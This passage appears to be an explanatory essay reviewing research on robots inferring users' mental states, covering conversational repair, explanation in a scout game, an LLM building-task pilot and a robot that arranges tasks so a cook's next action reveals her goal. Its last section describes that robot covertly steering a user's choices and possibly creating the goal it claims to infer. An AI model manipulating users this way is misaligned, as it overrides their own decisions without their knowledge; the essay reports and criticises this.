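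Another example is large language models, which he says respond sensibly by merely predicting the most plausible next action. But a network might predict people better if it kept track of what they believe and want. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models use the same internal mechanisms for theory-of-mind problems as for working out what a speaker implies. Given this evidence, we can't safely assume that a system trained on prediction doesn't infer mental states, though the evidence doesn't show that the models think about minds as people do.

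Some designers share Jung's doubts. For *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 13 sessions in which 26 AI practitioners in the United States designed everyday products that respond to users' mental states. The researchers concluded that a separate module for inferring mental states is unlikely to work well in daily life, because those states keep changing. They recommended continuous exchanges between user and system. The participants were imagining products, so the study is evidence of what practitioners expect but doesn't test whether such products work.

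### Repair needs an expectation

Jung wants robots to repair an interaction when expectations fail, so the robots must have expectations. These needn't be about anyone's goals. If a robot holds out a bowl and the cook pushes it away, the robot can tell that something is wrong just by expecting people to take what it offers.

Correcting the mistake is harder. Suppose there are seven other things she might want. A robot with no information about what she is making would need four more offers on average to find the right one. If it estimated an 80 per cent chance that she was making stew, it would offer the pan first and usually be right. It could also ask what she wants without guessing her goal, but it may need a model of her to understand the answer, as the earlier experiments with ambiguous requests showed.

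Repair can therefore reduce how much the robot has to infer without removing the need for inference. *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020) supports its central claim with simulations and a mathematical analysis. A listener who can signal trouble doesn't have to work out everything the speaker might have meant. Repair takes an extra turn, which is a small drawback when the robot has misheard "pan" but a large one when it has already poured the stock into the wrong dish.

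Repair sometimes means correcting the machine's model of the user. Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe such a case in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Their software agent, SAMI, has introduced students on an online master's course to one another for ten semesters and has served more than 11,000 users. It learns about students from their posts, and they often ask it to correct its records. In one example, a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as her current location. When she objects, the proposed design traces the mistake to the step that read her post, corrects the entry and explains what went wrong. If SAMI only apologised, it would keep recommending people in Seoul. The example shows that repair can require a model of the user, but because a location isn't a mental state, it doesn't show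 that repair requires a theory of the user's mind.

### Robots that explain what they think the user wants

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) combined inference with the kind of exchange that Jung has in mind. In its browser game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across a dangerous 20-by-20-tile map. The commander knows how much weight to give saving time, investigating bombs, exploring and collecting gold, but the scouts don't. In each round, every scout proposes a route, which the commander accepts or rejects.

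The scouts interpret these answers in two ways. Taken literally, an accepted route probably serves the goals that matter most. The scouts also assume that the commander is teaching. For each of the eight possible combinations of answers, they calculate how a literal learner's estimate of the weights θ would change, and they expect answers that bring it closer to the truth:

P(answers | θ) ∝ exp(−β × (distance from the updated estimate to θ)²)

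Consider the weight on saving time alone, and suppose it should be 0.7. One set of answers would raise a literal learner's estimate to 0.4, and another to 0.3. With β = 10, the scouts expect the commander to choose the first set about twice as often as the second. The scouts are therefore pragmatic robots, and real people taught them.

The study compared three groups of 45 students. The first saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief reason for each, such as that the route was among the fastest. The third saw a fuller explanation, which included the route's drawbacks and how the scouts' estimate of the commander's priorities was changing. The study then scored how well the scouts' ranking of the four goals matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The scores were 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring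 ties, the scouts put about 60, 70 and 75 per cent of pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The difference between brief and full explanations was not statistically significant.

People also had to estimate what the scouts believed. Those who saw only proposals did not improve during the game, and those who received full explanations did best. A pragmatic robot depends on its user having a fair idea of what it believes. Explanations did not significantly affect trust, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination in the end.

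Yuan and colleagues conclude that interaction alone is not enough for people and robots to understand each other. After about 15 rounds with the scouts, the group without explanations still hadn't learned what the scouts were aiming for. Jung could reply that an explanation is itself part of an interaction, and that yes-or-no answers leave little room to repair misunderstandings. But the explanations that best helped people understand the scouts included the scouts' estimate of the commander's hidden priorities.

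The scouts in all three groups used the same method of inference, so the experiment tested the effect of explanation, not whether the scouts needed to infer anything. It also had no literal scouts for comparison. The researchers assigned the priorities and excluded 13 participants from the results as statistical outliers.

### With and without goal inference

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026), a small pilot study, comes closer to testing whether inference helps. A person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both pictures.

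The robot infers the person's mental picture by Bayesian theory of mind, but it uses a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, instead of the Boltzmann rule to predict what someone with each possible picture would do. The robot can discuss the plan aloud, and a conventional program rejects physically impossible moves.

Five graduate students worked with this robot, a version of it that kept no estimate of their picture, and a robot trained by reinforcement learning. Their average trust score before the experiment was 68.6.

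| Robot | Average steps | Structures finished | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without it | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Four of the five people gave up on that robot in frustration after eight to fourteen steps, so the figure of 10.2 is not a completion time. The robot had trained with a partner of its own kind. In simulation the two finished all ten structures in five steps, but the robot finished none when its partner was a language model. Robots that have practised only with each other commonly fail this way, so the poor result with people is weak evidence about goal inference.

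Jung's argument bears on the comparison between the two language-model robots, which differed by 1.2 steps across five people. That difference could easily be chance. The robot without goal inference also finished every structure, so this task didn't require an explicit estimate of the person's goal. But that robot could still see the person's moves and hear what they said, and the language model may have inferred their goal without recording it. The pilot therefore tests whether writing the inference down as a list of probabilities helps, but it can't show whether a robot could manage with no inference at all.

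### Making people show what they want

Yuan's scouts proposed whichever plan they currently rated best. The researchers decided against having them propose the most informative plan, because a robot learns most from the questions it is least certain about, and asking those makes it look unreliable. In Ghose and colleagues' 2026 paper, the robot instead arranges the task so that the user's next action reveals her goal.

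They look for situations in which people with different goals would do different things. If π_i is the set of probabilities for the next action of someone with goal i, the score of a situation is

M = sum over all pairs of goals i and j of (difference between π_i and π_j)

Suppose a cook wants to make either salad or stew. While she is still fetching ingredients, she might fetch the same ones for either dish, so M is zero. Once everything is on the counter, she has to put the kale in the bowl or the pan. If she would choose the bowl nine times in ten when making salad and the pan nine times in ten when making stew, the two sets of probabilities differ by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing her put the kale in the bowl would then raise the robot's belief that she is making salad from 50 to 90 per cent.

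The robot therefore fetches the remaining ingredients itself and leaves the kale to her. It looks four moves ahead and prefers moves that suit many recipes, because these are unlikely to do harm if its guess is wrong, and moves that lead to a revealing choice. In simulation, it helped cook 30 different meals, which took 18.7 steps on average. The researchers also ran two meals on a real robot arm. The table shows how many unnecessary steps each method added.

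| Robot's method | Simulation, average | Real robot, smoothie | Real robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads the user to a revealing choice | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Seeks as much information as possible | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Seeks revealing choices but ignores earlier steps | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Updates its belief without leading her | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

All four methods infer the user's goal, so the table shows the added benefit of acting on the user. This supports Jung's advice to treat actions as probes. Probing also needs more inference than passive observation, because the robot has to predict what people with each goal would do in situations that haven't happened yet.

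The simulated cooks followed valid recipes without error. In the real kitchen, one of the researchers played the cook, so the study doesn't show how the method works with ordinary users. The robot needs a list of all possible goals and of the ways people might pursue them. The method assumes that users act rationally, make no mistakes and never change their minds. It also assumes that the user and robot take turns, with no option to wait.

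### When revealing a goal becomes steering

Ghose and colleagues openly say that their robot gets its information by doing the general-purpose jobs itself, which leaves fewer for the user, "effectively pushing them to take specific actions". If she has already decided on salad, this inconveniences her little, since she does the same work in a different order. She might have preferred to fetch the vegetables and leave the kale until later, but the robot's score gives no weight to that preference.

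The pressure matters more if she hasn't decided what to make. If only the kale is left, she might put it in the bowl because the bowl is nearer. The robot would then assign a 90 per cent probability to salad and fetch the dressing, and she might go along with it. This would be a success by the robot's measures, since it guessed correctly and early and no steps were wasted, but the robot would have helped to create the goal it was meant to infer. The experiments could not detect this effect because every simulated cook had a fixed recipe from the start.

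The same method works against people. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot shows itself so that the hider flees towards a spot where the escape routes diverge. It then moves out of view and watches which way the hider goes. With real robots, and a researcher controlling the hider, the seeker took 27 time steps on average to catch it. A seeker that explored at random took 39 more, and one that simply tried to get close took 24 more. Unlike hiders, who know that the seeker is trying to outwit them, a cook may not realise that her robot has left her the kale on purpose.

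Ghose and colleagues list several limits of their method, but they don't discuss whether users would agree to such influence. They suggest combining the method with language, which could also make the influence visible. The robot could say that everything is ready and ask whether the kale goes in the bowl or the pan. It would get the same information, and the user could answer that she hasn't decided yet.
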